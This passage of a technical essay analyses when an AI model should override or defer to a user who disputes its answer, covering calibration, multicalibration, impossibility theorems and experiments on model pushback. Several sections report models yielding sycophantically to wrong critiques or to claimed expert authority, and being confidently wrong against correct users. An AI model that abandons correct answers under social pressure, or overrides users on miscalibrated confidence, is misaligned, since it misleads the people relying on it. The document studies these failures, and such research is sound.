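The Brier score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it also rises when a model makes more errors. OpenBioLLM-70B's fall in accuracy would raise a constant forecaster's score by 0.034, and its own score rose by about 0.032, so its confidence was as informative as before relative to a constant forecaster. GPT-4.1-mini's results are better evidence of a calibration problem. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 points and its confidence by only 0.1, so the gap between them grew from about 13 to 16 points. An override rule based on that confidence would contradict a doctor as often as before and be wrong more often.

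The researchers also describe a question that GPT-5.1 answered without answer options. It originally attributed a patient's kidney failure, correctly, to cirrhosis of the liver. With the added sentence, it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence remained high.

### Events after the training data end

The dispute between Karpathy and Gemini 3 about the year belongs to another group, questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended. A good overall average can hide a few errors on such questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.90, and 20 of them concern events after its training data ended. It gets 2 of those 20 right and 898 of the other 980. Overall it is right 90 percent of the time and perfectly calibrated, but on the 20 recent questions its confidence is 80 points too high.

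The correction algorithm would detect this group at a tolerance of 0.01, because 0.02 × 0.8² = 0.0128. It would miss the group if recent questions made up only 1 percent of the total. The correction would lower the confidence on these questions to 0.10, and the assistant would then defer to any user with more than a 10 percent chance of being right.

It is hard to tell which questions belong in the group. A developer could have the model label each question, as Detommaso and colleagues did for topics, but a model that treats 2024 as the current year cannot reliably identify questions about later events. The assistant's software can solve part of the problem by comparing the system clock with the end date of the training data. This is enough for a question about today's date, but not for one such as who runs a certain company, which mentions no date and whose answer may have changed.

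Developers also cannot collect questions about events after the training data end until those events have happened, and the group of such questions grows for as long as people use the model. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only prompts that resemble the calibration set, so a correction fitted in the month of release will be out of date a year later. The closest evidence in the published tests comes from prediction-market questions about future events, on which every model was overconfident. Answering those questions requires a forecast, however, while a user who corrects an assistant about the date is reporting a fact.

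### Where the groups run out

Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection. A model can be calibrated on medical questions and on Hindi questions but not on medical questions in Hindi, unless the developer adds that intersection to the collection. A model can also lose more accuracy at an intersection than in either group. In Testoni and Calixto's study, the accuracy of the open medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B fell by 2.4 points when the patient was homosexual, by 1.1 when the patient was Catholic, and by 5.6 when the patient was both. Some groups depend on facts that the assistant never sees, for example because the user keeps them private.

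Chen and colleagues partly avoid having to name groups. To find regions where the model's accuracy differs from its confidence, they trained a decision tree, a program that divides cases by a series of yes/no tests, on the model's internal representation of each question. They checked on a separate part of the data that the regions were real. The method can find groups that nobody thought of, but only if the representation distinguishes them and the data contain enough examples.

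The amount of data limits the number of groups. To estimate an accuracy of about 80 percent to within 5 points, a developer needs about 250 answers. With ten confidence levels, that makes 2,500 answers per group. Suppose she records ten yes/no features of each question, which give 20 overlapping groups. If every feature divides the questions evenly and the answers are spread evenly over the confidence levels, 5,000 questions are enough, because each one counts toward ten groups. If she wants a separate group for every combination of the ten features, she has 1,024 groups and needs about 2.5 million questions with known answers. Using smaller samples does more harm than leaving some errors uncorrected, because the algorithm corrects the largest apparent gaps, and those tend to be the ones that chance has exaggerated.

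The finest possible grouping puts each question in its own group. Calibration then means that the confidence equals the true probability that this particular answer is right, which is the p that an override rule needs. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove that nobody can verify this from a finite set of data. They consider a forecaster that predicts a continuous quantity, such as a crime rate, and always gives the same forecast for the same input. For any test that sometimes approves such a forecaster, there is another possible world in which the forecaster is badly wrong about practically every input and the test approves it at least as often. The same holds for a guarantee of calibration within every sufficiently large group, including groups that nobody named.

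A model's answers could each have an 80 percent chance of being right, or 80 percent of them could be certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong. If each question appears only once in the data, samples from the two cases look the same, with about four in five answers right and no pattern to the errors. But a confidence of 0.80 is correct for every answer in the first case and for none in the second.

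Zhao and colleagues get around their own result by randomizing the forecasts. A forecaster that gives a different random forecast each time can be calibrated for each individual case, but this guarantee is weaker, and averaging the forecasts removes it. An override rule that used such a forecaster might contradict a user, then defer to them on the same question a minute later.

What remains hidden among answers with equal confidence has a name and a measure. Let t be the true probability that a given answer is right, and r, as before, the accuracy of all answers at its level of confidence c. The Brier score then splits as follows:

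Brier score = average of (c − r)² + average of (r − t)² + average of t(1 − t)

The first term is the calibration loss, which Murphy called reliability. The second is the grouping loss, the error that comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The third is the loss that no forecaster could remove. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a calibrated test that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6. The patients with this score could be made up of two equal groups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which 20 percent do. The grouping loss at that score would then be 0.4² = 0.16, although the calibration loss is zero.

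Nobody can observe t, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a minimum for the grouping loss. They divide the answers at each confidence level into regions and measure how much accuracy differs between them. Putting different confidence figures into one bin creates artificial differences, which they subtract. Differences inside a region go undetected, so the true grouping loss is at least as large as the estimate, and an estimate of zero would not rule it out. In the capitals example, dividing by topic reveals a grouping loss of 0.0225. Dividing further, for instance by how obscure the theorem is, might reveal more.

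The true probability t also depends on what information is allowed. A factual question has a fixed answer, so for someone who knows it, t is either 0 or 1. With t defined this way, the entire Brier score of a calibrated model is grouping loss. For an override rule, the grouping loss that matters is what the assistant could remove using the information it has, such as the topic, the language, the date and its own reasoning.

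A low average loss can hide large errors in a small group, because an average over all questions gives that group little weight. On the birth-year questions, Chen and colleagues estimated Mistral-7B's grouping loss at about a sixth of its calibration loss, which was itself small, yet the model's confidence was badly wrong on questions about Indian and Chinese people. A minimum estimate can also miss part of the loss. A developer should therefore check each group that matters separately, with enough answers in each, before an assistant uses its confidence to contradict users who ask about them.

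## Calibration given that the user disagrees

A model's calibration on all questions doesn't take into account whether the user has given a different answer. Disagreement cases are those in which the user's claim and the model's answer differ, and the model's win rate is the share of these cases in which it is right. A perfectly calibrated model can have a very low win rate, because calibration also counts the questions on which the user and the model agree.

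### One pair of accuracies, many win rates

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, each with a confidence of 0.90, and gets 900 right, while the user gets 850 right. The share of their disagreements in which the model is right depends on how many questions both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Both right | Only the model right | Only the user right | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
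| 15 | 765 | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 75 | 825 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 100 | 850 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the model and the user make their errors independently. The model's calibration and the user's accuracy are the same in every row, so a developer cannot use them to determine which row describes her users.

If false overrides and wrongful deference are equally bad, the difference between the rows does not affect whether the assistant should override, because the model wins more than half of the disputes in every row. It matters if a false override is three times as bad (K = 3D), because the assistant then needs a win rate above 75 percent to override. In the first row, the loss is 100 × 3D = 300D from always overriding and 150D from always deferring. In the last row, it is zero from overriding and 50D from deferring.

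How much the user's errors overlap with the model's also depends on what the user has already seen. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the model's two leading answers on the questions where it was least confident. This raised the participants' accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly, but by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it answered incorrectly. Such help removes disputes in which the model would have been right and leaves most of those in which it would have been wrong. A win rate measured on people who have not seen the model's answers is therefore probably too high for people who have.

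### The user's average accuracy

Suppose the model now answers 5,000 questions, again with a confidence of 0.90 throughout, and the same user is right on 85 percent of them. She is right on 95 percent of the 1,000 questions in her own field and on 82.5 percent of the other 4,000. The table covers the 1,000 questions in her field.

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 880 | 20 |
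| **Model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The model and the user disagree on 90 questions, and the model is right on 20 of them, a win rate of 22 percent. An assistant that compares its confidence of 0.90 with the user's average of 0.85 will override her in all 90 disputes, and 70 of those will be false overrides.

The model's confidence is accurate here, since 900 of the 1,000 answers are right. With equal losses, the assistant also doesn't need to look at the disagreement cases separately. The questions that the model and the user both get right cancel when we subtract one accuracy from the other, so p − q, in the notation of the override rule, always has the same sign on all cases at a given confidence as on the disputed ones. Here it is (900 − 950)/1,000 on all the questions and (20 − 70)/90 on the disagreement cases. The assistant would have made the right choice by comparing 0.90 with 0.95, the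 user's accuracy on these questions. Instead it used an average that included 4,000 questions of another kind.

When the losses are unequal, the rule depends on the ratio p/q, which does change when only disagreements are counted. If wrongful deference is twice as bad as a false override, the assistant should override when p/q is above 0.5. The ratio is 900/950, or 0.95, over all 1,000 questions, which favors overriding, but 20/70, or 0.29, on the disagreement cases, which favors deferring. Overriding in all 90 disputes would give a total loss of 70K = 35D, compared with 20D for deferring. A developer in this position needs the model's win rate in the disputes, which is 0.22. The model's confidence would match that rate, instead of being 0.90, if it were calibrated on the disagreement cases alone.

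### No fixed formula is safe

It would save a developer much work if one formula could combine the model's confidence with the user's and pick an answer, without any data on how their errors overlap. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such formula comes with even a modest guarantee. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Two or more parties each state a probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes, and each party is perfectly calibrated.
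- A fixed rule turns these probabilities into one answer, without chance and without learning from results.
- All errors are equally bad.
- A guarantee has to hold for every set of questions on which the parties are calibrated, however contrived.

A rule is "reliable" in the theorem's sense if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party. This is a low bar, since a reliable rule may still do worse than the better party on its own. The theorem states that every reliable rule follows the same party every time, except when another party is completely certain. (When the party it follows says exactly 0.5, the rule may give either answer, as long as it is always the same one.) The only rules that give an assistant this guarantee are therefore, in essence, always overriding the user or always deferring.

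Take the rule of going with whoever is surer. The set of 82 questions below, built by the method of the proof, defeats it.

| Questions | Correct answer | Model's probability of yes | User's probability of yes | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes (wrong) |
| 36 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes (wrong) |
| 36 | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
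| 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 1 | Yes |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the model gives 0.9 on 40 questions, and the answer to 36 of those is yes. The model and the user each make five errors alone, but the rule makes eight. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55 on the same eight questions, so it leads to the same errors.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule does not always follow the user, it goes against her at some pair of probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.2. Peng and colleagues build a small set of questions around that pair, like the first three rows, in which the rule's answer at the pair is always wrong. On this set the user is more accurate than the rule, and the model is at least as accurate as the rule. They build a second set around a pair at which the rule goes against the model, like the last three rows. On the two sets combined, the rule is less accurate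 than either the user or the model. A rule that answers "no" whenever the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 would make no errors on these 82 questions, but it would be less accurate than both on a different set.

The exception for certainty follows from calibration. If a calibrated party assigns a probability of exactly 1, the answer is always yes, whatever anyone else believes. One party can therefore make all the decisions while the other corrects it only when certain. A probability of 0.95 is not enough, because a party that is right on 95% of the questions to which it gives that figure may still be wrong on most of the ones the other party disputes. Current models cannot use the exception, because about a fifth of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with full confidence in Dai and Wang's tests were wrong.

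The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that sensible rules often fail. Peng and colleagues point to two conditions under which combining opinions is known to work. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a majority of independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, beats any single juror. A developer cannot assume that users and a model are independent. The other is data on how the parties' predictions relate to the correct answers. A rule fitted to such data would soon learn that the answer is always no when the model says 0.9 and the user says 0.2, and the theorem does not apply to a rule that has learned this. The theorem also does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, or to other measures of error. Under squared error, for instance, the average of the probabilities never does worse than the worst party.

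### When higher confidence should count for less

Even when a developer has the data and fits a threshold to it, the rule can fail if it has the wrong shape. In the impossibility result of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the decision maker knows both confidences and may use any monotone rule, meaning that if she acts at one pair of confidences, she also acts when either is higher. The table gives an example with 2,000 yes/no questions, where "acting" means keeping the model's answer.

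| Model's confidence | User | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Accepts the answer | 950 | 890 | 94% |
| 0.9 | Disputes it | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.7 | Accepts the answer | 800 | 580 | 73% |
| 0.7 | Disputes it | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, with 900 right out of 1,000 at 0.9 and 700 out of 1,000 at 0.7. The pattern is also plausible. Few people dispute a well-known fact unless they have a reason, such as news that came after the model's training data, while many dispute an obscure one because of a vague memory. If wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring are equally bad, the best rule is to override the user at 0.7 and defer at 0.9, which gets 160 of the 250 disputes right. No monotone rule does as well, since always overriding gets 130 right, always deferring gets 120, and overriding only at 0.9 gets 90.

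Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such cases exist. More data about the questions would not remove them. The best monotone rule can fall short even if the model's confidence is the exact probability of being right given everything the model has access to, because the person has other information. For example, a doctor may have examined the patient, or a user may have looked out of the window.

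They then define a property that rules these cases out. A model's confidence is human-aligned if the share of right answers never falls when the model's confidence rises, the person's confidence rises, or both do. Approximate alignment allows small violations, up to a tolerance α. In the example the violation is 0.40, because the share falls from 60 to 20 percent between the two groups of disputed answers. Some monotone rule is optimal under perfect alignment. Under approximate alignment, some monotone rule loses at most α × (D + 1.5K) per case compared with the best rule, when their utilities are written as the losses D and K. If K = D, this limit is D per case at a violation of 0.40, which is too loose to guarantee anything, and a tenth of D at 0.04.

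One way to get alignment is to multicalibrate the model's confidence, treating each level of the person's confidence as a group. Answers with a confidence of c are then right in a fraction c of cases at every level of the person's confidence, so the share right depends only on c and rises with it. In the example, the correction would replace 0.9 with 0.94 when the user accepts the answer and 0.20 when she disputes it, and would replace 0.7 with 0.73 when she accepts and 0.60 when she disputes. A threshold of 0.5 on the new figures gives the best rule. These groups do not overlap, so a developer can recalibrate each one separately, but the model's confidence can no longer be fixed before the user speaks.

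### Evidence from people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for violations of alignment in 15,063 predictions that 471 people in the United States made with advice from a classifier. The people judged the period of a painting, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence before and after they saw the classifier's. Higher confidence from the classifier moved them further in its direction, whatever they had thought at first, as a monotone rule requires. The city task had only one violation, and the income task had the most, the largest of which was 0.298.

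The participants did better with advice than without it on all four tasks, but they beat the classifier alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. This fits the theory, but the results on two other tasks weaken the case for it. On the income task, the violations were large, yet the advised participants told true from false almost as well as the classifier, with an area under the curve of 79.9 percent against 80.0. On the painting task, the largest violation was only 0.058, yet the participants reached 82.0 percent and the classifier 86.7, so something other than misalignment must explain most of that gap. The tasks also differed in many respects, and the researchers ask for caution because they had no experiment in which only alignment changed.

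Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them only to supply calibration data. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. She then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change her guess.

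The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each confidence figure, one pile had a larger share of red cards than the figure and another had a share smaller by the same amount. The experimenters controlled alignment through the cards they showed. One group saw a fair sample, and a second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. A third group saw a sample that hid the difference, so between two piles with the same AI confidence, people felt surer of red for the one with less of it. A fourth group saw the same kind of sample as the third, but the experimenters had multicalibrated its AI on the participants' confidence.

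| Sample of cards | Largest violation of alignment | ECE of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Hides the difference | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Hides the difference, AI multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The third group had the worst alignment, but its AI had a lower ECE than those of the two better aligned groups, so a developer who chose by ECE would have picked the wrong AI.

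The researchers measured how often the final guess was the best one, the color of most of the pile. When the first guess had been wrong, the two better aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than the third group, by at least 15 percentage points. This advantage may not come from alignment alone, because the third group's cards were also poorer evidence. The fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it differed from the third only in the AI's confidence. Multicalibration cut the largest alignment violation from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the rate of best guesses by about 2 points, whether the first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was decisive when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The effect is small, but the researchers expect a larger one with finer bins or more calibration data.

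According to their appendix, the best monotone rule would have scored almost the same in every group, while people's actual scores differed more. Poor alignment seems to have hurt people mainly by making a good rule harder to find, rather than by making one impossible.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures that difficulty by regret, the total loss over T decisions compared with the best rule. Without alignment, a learner must find out separately what to do at each combination of the two confidences. With 4 levels for the person and 13 for the AI, as in the card game, there are 52 combinations. Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only 4 thresholds, one for each level of the person's confidence. Let H be the number of levels for the person and B the number for the AI. Without alignment, any learner's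 regret can be as large as the order of √(H × B × T), while under perfect alignment a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(H × T × log T). The gain is large only when the AI uses many levels of confidence. With 13 levels and 1,000 decisions, the regret bound under alignment is about a quarter lower, ignoring constant factors.

They tested this by replaying the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to learning algorithms. In all cases except the income task, the algorithms that looked for thresholds had less regret than one that treated every combination separately. It was enough that the share of positive outcomes rose with the AI's confidence at each level of the person's confidence, even if alignment was imperfect. The income task did not meet this condition. The test had no new participants, so the result describes how hard the problem is, not how people learn.

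People may be better at interpreting an AI's confidence than the theory assumes. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned over many rounds to predict from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. Their predictions improved even when the experimenters reversed the scale, so that higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. In both studies, as in the dot experiment, participants found out the right answer after every decision, which is rare in conversation.

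### Finding out what the user adds

All of this assumes that the person's disagreement carries information that the model lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a way to test that assumption:

1. The developer chooses a class of models that she could realistically use.
2. She divides the cases into groups within which no model in the class is more than weakly related to the outcome. To those models, the cases in a group look the same.
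3. Within each group, she checks whether the person's judgment is related to the outcome. If it is, the person contributes something that the models cannot.
4. She fits a simple formula in each group that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment. Where the judgment is uninformative, the fit gives it no weight.

They prove that, in each group, the result's squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, apart from a small error term that depends on how alike the cases in the group are. The factor of four arises because a straight-line fit lowers the squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the judgment, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most a quarter.

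The model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to all 1,000 questions in the user's field, so they form a group of this kind. The outcome is whether the model is right, and the judgment is whether the user agrees. The model is right on 880 of the 910 questions where the user agrees and on 20 of the 90 where the user disagrees. Replacing 0.90 with 0.97 when the user agrees and 0.22 when the user disagrees lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.045, so information that the user had and the model lacked accounts for half of the apparent uncertainty.

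Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, which eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for atelectasis, a collapse of part or all of a lung. On average, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in one group of 148 patients (29.6 percent of the sample), all eight algorithms reported atelectasis in every patient. The three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9, 47.6 and 19.0 percent of the patients in that group who didn't have it, and detected it in 84.0, 72.6 and 93.4 percent of those who did.

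These rates show that the radiologists added information, but not that an algorithm should have deferred to them. The percentages fit a group of 106 patients with the condition and 42 without. Reporting a collapse for everyone would be right 106 times, and following the radiologists would be right 107, 97 and 107 times. If a radiologist's "no" counts as a dispute, the algorithms are right in 49, 59 and 47 percent of the disputes, compared with 72 percent of the whole group. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding and deferring work almost equally well for two of the radiologists, and the algorithm should overrule the third. A missed collapse is probably worse than a needless check, which would favor keeping the algorithms' answer in all three cases.

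A person who is less accurate than a model on average can also add information, so lower average accuracy is not enough reason to ignore them. In a second test, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and predicted whether each team had succeeded. The best set of participants was right 67.3 percent of the time and an algorithm 72.2 percent, but the participants' predictions were related to the outcome in every group of photographs that the models could not tell apart.

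The gain from using human judgment can still be small. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, for whom a standard score estimates the risk. Physicians admitted 86 percent of them, though only about 42 percent needed treatment or came to harm. The researchers sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further, and the physicians' decisions were still informative within groups. But using those decisions lowered the squared error on 724 held-out patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

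Deferring to physicians only in some groups was more useful. One policy left the decision to the physician in a single group and automated the other 86 percent of cases. It admitted 53.6 percent of the patients who did not need to stay, compared with 77.0 percent for the physicians. But it caught 97.4 percent of those who needed to stay, below the 99 percent that clinical guidelines require.

### What an assistant can know about its user

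A chat assistant usually has only the conversation, whereas a hospital knows who its physicians are and learns what happened to the patients. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest testing alignment by collecting a person's confidence on many decisions together with the outcomes, but few users give an assistant either. Users' stated confidence is also noisy, which the researchers say can distort both the test and the correction.

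The assistant can observe the kind of question and the message itself. Some questions are about things the user can see and the model cannot, such as today's date, the contents of a cupboard or the rules of the user's workplace. Even an untrained user is usually right about these. A message may also contain a reason or a source. Alur and colleagues extend their method to free text, such as a physician's notes, as long as the developer can turn the text into a calibrated prediction. By the same logic, the developer could collect disputes with known answers and train a classifier to estimate from the user's message how likely the model is to be right. She would not need to know the user's average accuracy or how much the user's errors overlap with the model's, because the disputes already reflect both.

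Many users also mention their expertise, but none of these experiments varied what participants claimed about theirs. Some invented figures give an idea of how much such a claim should count. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are experts who are right 95 percent of the time, the rest are right 60 percent of the time, and half of the experts mention their expertise. If 5 percent of the non-experts falsely claim to be experts, there are 50 true claims and 45 false ones. People who claim expertise are then right 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for everyone else.

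Suppose a model answers a yes/no question with a confidence of 0.90, and its errors are independent of the user's. If the user disagrees, the probability that the model is right is 0.71 when the user claims expertise and 0.85 when the user does not. With K = 3D, the assistant should defer to the user who claims expertise and override the one who does not, even though nearly half of the claims of expertise are false.

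The result depends heavily on the rate of false claims. Once more than about 7 percent of non-experts make them, the probability rises above 0.75 and the assistant should override both users. The rate is likely to rise, because users who notice that the assistant gives way to doctors have a reason to claim to be doctors. A rate estimated from conversations before the assistant gave weight to such claims would then be too low. A reason or source that the assistant can check does not lose its value when more users falsely claim expertise.

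## What happens to a model's confidence when the user pushes back

A model yields when a user objects to its answer and it adopts the user's answer instead. Most experiments on pushback count how often models yield, but that number alone is hard to interpret, because a model that yields often may be accepting good corrections that a model that never yields would ignore. An override rule needs a model that yields when the user is right and keeps its answer when the user is wrong.

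### Sensitivity and criterion

*Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (2026), a working report by a single researcher, applies signal detection theory to this choice. If the model was wrong and the objection correct, yielding is a hit and holding on is a miss. If the model was right and the objection wrong, yielding is a false alarm and holding on is a correct rejection. A miss is therefore a false override, and a false alarm is what the table of four outcomes called sycophantic deference. Two numbers summarize the results:

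d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells correct objections from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model yields to objections in general. It is negative for a model that yields easily and positive for one that tends to keep its answer.

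The three imaginary assistants below all have a d′ of 1.5. The last column shows the win rate at which each criterion is best, assuming that a false override is three times as bad as wrongful deference (K = 3D) and that one side is right in every dispute.

| Assistant | Criterion | Yields to correct objections | Yields to wrong objections | Best at a win rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 49% |
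| Balanced | 0 | 77% | 23% | 75% |
| Stubborn | +0.75 | 50% | 7% | 90% |

On a test with only wrong objections, the stubborn assistant would score far above the others, although it is no better at recognizing a good objection. The best criterion is ln(wD/((1 − w)K))/d′, where w is the win rate, or how often the model is right when users object, and D and K are the losses. At a win rate of 75 percent, the compliant and the stubborn assistant each lose 42.5D over 100 disputes, and the balanced one loses 34D. Raising the balanced assistant's sensitivity, d′, to 2.5 would reduce its loss to 16D, so in this example better sensitivity helps more than adjusting the criterion.

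A model can have some sensitivity without considering the objection. Suppose an assistant yields whenever its confidence is below a threshold, whatever the user says. Its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, so it yields more often when it is wrong. If its confidence has an AUROC of 0.77, its d′ is 1.04, under the same bell-curve assumption as in the formula for joint accuracy. A model's d′ is evidence that it assesses what the user says only if it is higher than confidence alone would produce.

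The working report measured both numbers for six open models on 969 questions about science and common sense. After each answer, the model received a critique that correctly explained the error if the answer was wrong, or claimed a nonexistent error if it was right.

| Model | Yields to correct critiques | Yields to wrong critiques | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 99% | 82% | 1.55 | −1.69 |
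| Qwen3.5 2B | 99% | 87% | 1.06 | −1.67 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96% | 52% | 1.65 | −0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 36% | 1.79 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 93% | 38% | 1.82 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64% | 10% | 1.64 | +0.47 |

Gemma 4 26B-A4B yielded to the fewest wrong critiques, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct ones, and its d′ was no higher than that of three other models. Most of its apparent resistance to sycophancy comes from a higher criterion for accepting critiques. The 2B version of Qwen3.5 answered more questions correctly than the 0.8B version (59 against 47 percent) but had a lower d′, so a more accurate model is not always better at telling correct critiques from wrong ones.

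Confidence affected yielding only in the larger Qwen models. The 9B version yielded to 22 percent of wrong critiques when its confidence in its first answer was above its median and to 51 percent when it was below. For the 0.8B version, the figures were 81 and 83 percent.

All these critiques contained reasons. In an earlier test, critiques that were identical except for the letter of the suggested answer gave a d′ of only 0.3, compared with 1.2 for specific critiques on the same questions and model. Many users object without giving a reason, so the d′ values in the table are probably too high for ordinary pushback.

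The researcher also added a sentence after each critique saying that a panel of reviewers had voted five to two for the wrong course of action. The d′ of Qwen3.5 9B fell from 1.53 to −0.10, and that of Gemma 4 26B-A4B from 1.48 to 0.60. With a vote of four to three, Qwen3.5 9B kept a d′ of 0.63. Its five-to-two result shows that a vote can cancel out everything a model gains from the content of a critique. The researcher concludes that the models treat social authority as evidence. That is not unreasonable, because a reviewers' vote normally is evidence, and a model could not know that this panel was always wrong.

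### Certainty and wrong suggestions

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how far a model's uncertainty predicts whether it will yield. Their procedure, called MUSE, has two steps:

1. The researchers ask the model the same question many times and record the share p of runs that end in each answer. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 if every run gives the same answer, 1 bit if the runs split evenly between two answers, and 2 bits if they split evenly among four.
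2. The model chooses among four options, one of which is right. The researchers then offer a fifth option, which is always wrong, and ask the model to decide between its first choice and the new option. The switch rate is the share of cases in which it takes the new option.

They tested six open models on about 3,200 difficult questions in medicine, economics and business, with 100 runs per question. They also tested GPT-5.4 on 300 questions from each of the four question sets, with 50 runs per question.

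| Questions | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, entropy above zero | Average of seven models, zero entropy | Average of seven models, entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

In almost every comparison, models switched answers more often when they were uncertain. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where the switch rate rose from 7.0 to 77.2 percent, but Olmo 3.1 32B switched slightly less often when uncertain on business questions. Uncertainty was common. GPT-5.4 gave varying answers to about a tenth of the economics questions and nearly half of the business questions.

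Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute switching above it to uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the model gives the same answer in all 50 runs. They argue that earlier tests overstate sycophancy by counting both kinds of switching. The distinction is useful because a model should change its answer more easily when it is unsure, as it would under any rule with a confidence threshold. But "pure sycophancy" is too strong a label. In the main experiment, the researchers only asked the model to consider an alternative option and did not say that the user believed it. A model can also have zero measured entropy without being certain, since one that chooses an answer 99 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of choosing it in all 50 runs.

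Models switched most often when the researchers suggested the most plausible wrong option, meaning the one the model had chosen most often among the question's nine wrong options. They switched less often when the suggestion was the least popular wrong option or a random one. Part of this difference may not be due to pressure. When a model's usual answer to the full question was wrong, that answer was also the most popular wrong option. The researchers had removed it from the first four options, so a model that switched to it was returning to the answer it already favored.

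To test the effect of authority, the researchers used three versions of the prompt. One offered the new option neutrally, one said the user believed it was correct, and one said an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Models generally switched more often as the authority rose. On the economics questions, attributing the option to experts made Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 switch more often even at zero entropy, while in GPT-5.4 it only changed how switching increased with uncertainty. The experts were third parties, so the experiment does not measure how models respond to users who claim expertise themselves.

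Every suggestion in MUSE was wrong, so the experiment measures false alarms but not hits and cannot yield a d′. GPT-5.4's lower switch rates could reflect better judgment of the suggestions or only a higher criterion. Guo and colleagues recommend that an assistant be more open to correction with physicians and hold its position more firmly with patients. This amounts to choosing a different criterion for each group based on that group's win rate and losses.

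### What a suggestion does to the confidence number

A user's suggestion can affect both the model's final answer and its confidence in that answer. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) studied this by having open models answer difficult questions with fixed answers and predict how unfinished conversations, such as negotiations, would end. Simulated users suggested right or wrong answers and sometimes added that they were about 20 or 80 percent sure.

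On the conversations, wrong suggestions from users lowered the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B by 45 points, and right ones raised it by 31. The users' stated confidence made little difference. On the questions with fixed answers, wrong suggestions lowered the same model's accuracy by 17.8 points when users said they were 80 percent sure and by 15.3 points when they said they were 20 percent sure. A model that took stated confidence into account would have discounted the hesitant suggestions much more.

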